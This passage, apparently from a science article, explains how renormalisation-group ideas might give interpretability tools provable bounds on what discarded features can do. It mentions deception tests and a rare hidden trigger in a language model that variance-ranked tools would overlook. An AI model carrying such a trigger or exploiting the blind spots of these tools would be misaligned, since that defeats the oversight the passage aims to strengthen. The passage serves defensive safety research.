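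Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are a more promising case because they have a scale built in. Adding noise to a photograph washes out textures first and the overall composition last, and the network learns to reverse this process step by step. Greenspan and colleagues regard this as one of the clearest examples of renormalisation-like behaviour in AI, though not as an exact parallel. They also describe work in which researchers analysed an artificial dataset built from parts within parts and predicted that, if noise is added to an image and then removed, the chance of recovering the original class should collapse at a critical noise level. The researchers then found this transition in real data. The prediction came from the structure of the data, so it is more direct evidence for a hierarchy of scales in images than for a fixed point shared by networks.

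### Bounding what interpretability leaves out

Greenspan and colleagues want to use RG for AI safety. Every interpretability tool discards some information. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and PCA drops the directions with little variance. These tools are useful, but they give no upper bound on how much the discarded part could affect the network's behaviour. A dangerous behaviour such as deception might depend on that part.

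The proposal for scale-aware interpretability distinguishes two kinds of renormalisation. Implicit renormalisation is the coarse-graining a network does during training and use. Explicit renormalisation is done afterwards by a researcher's tool, and its cutoff should match the finest detail the network has learned. The tool would take a set of features, a notion of scale, an observable such as the score on a deception test, and the largest acceptable change in that observable. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of the rest.

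They call the property behind such a bound separation of scales. Write c for the coarse features that the tool keeps, d for the fine detail that it discards, and X for the observable. Separation of scales then means that

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for any two allowed versions d and d′ of the detail, where ε is the error budget.

A worst-case bound guarantees more about an individual system than universality does. Hot magnets made of different atoms are universal in the sense that their block magnetisation has the same bell-shaped distribution. In a block of 1,024 atoms, the total spin has a standard deviation of 32. Flipping 100 atoms at random typically changes the total by about 20, which is within the normal variation. Flipping 100 atoms that all point up changes it by 200, more than six standard deviations. A worst-case bound has to cover this rare, carefully chosen disturbance, but universality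 holds despite it because it describes only typical magnets.

Separation of scales also does not require different networks to learn the same features. Lin's transformers used different frequencies for modular addition depending on the random seed. A researcher could still try to prove, for one of these networks, that the unused frequencies have almost no effect on its answers. This may be enough for safety, since a developer needs a guarantee about the model it is about to release.

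The hardest cases are what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under renormalisation but still control the large-scale result. Take a magnet whose energy at magnetisation m is

−m² + um⁴

where u is small and shrinks as the procedure continues. The energy is lowest at m = 1/√(2u), which is about 7 for u = 0.01 and about 71 for u = 0.0001. With u = 0 there is no minimum at all. Dropping u because it is small would therefore ruin the description. A hidden trigger in a language model could behave in a similar way. If a feature is active on one input in a million, its variance is about 0.000001, and a tool that ranks features by variance will put it near the bottom of the list, even if it completely changes what the model does.

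Nobody has yet demonstrated separation of scales for a realistic trained network. Greenspan and colleagues propose, as future work, a toy model for studying how features combine across scales, followed by a general tool for real models. They expect rigorous results in simple settings first and accept that the guarantees may weaken in larger systems. They do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense of field theory, and they expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence".

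A looser correspondence might still produce useful tools, but it makes the promised guarantees harder to obtain. In physics, locality limits the effect of fine detail on large-scale behaviour, and networks would need a substitute for it. Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic bound reasonably achievable and treat a strict one as the ideal. The difference matters for safety because a behaviour that is extremely unlikely on ordinary inputs may be easy to trigger on purpose.

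They suggest testing a scheme by disturbing only the discarded directions and checking whether the observable stays within its error budget. The flat part of Jessica Howard and colleagues' loss curve comes from an early test of this kind, which used random disturbances and took the average loss as the observable. If 1,000 random disturbances cause no failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such disturbances would cause one. The researcher would still have to search deliberately to find the equivalent of the 100 upward-pointing atoms, and would need a proof to rule it out.
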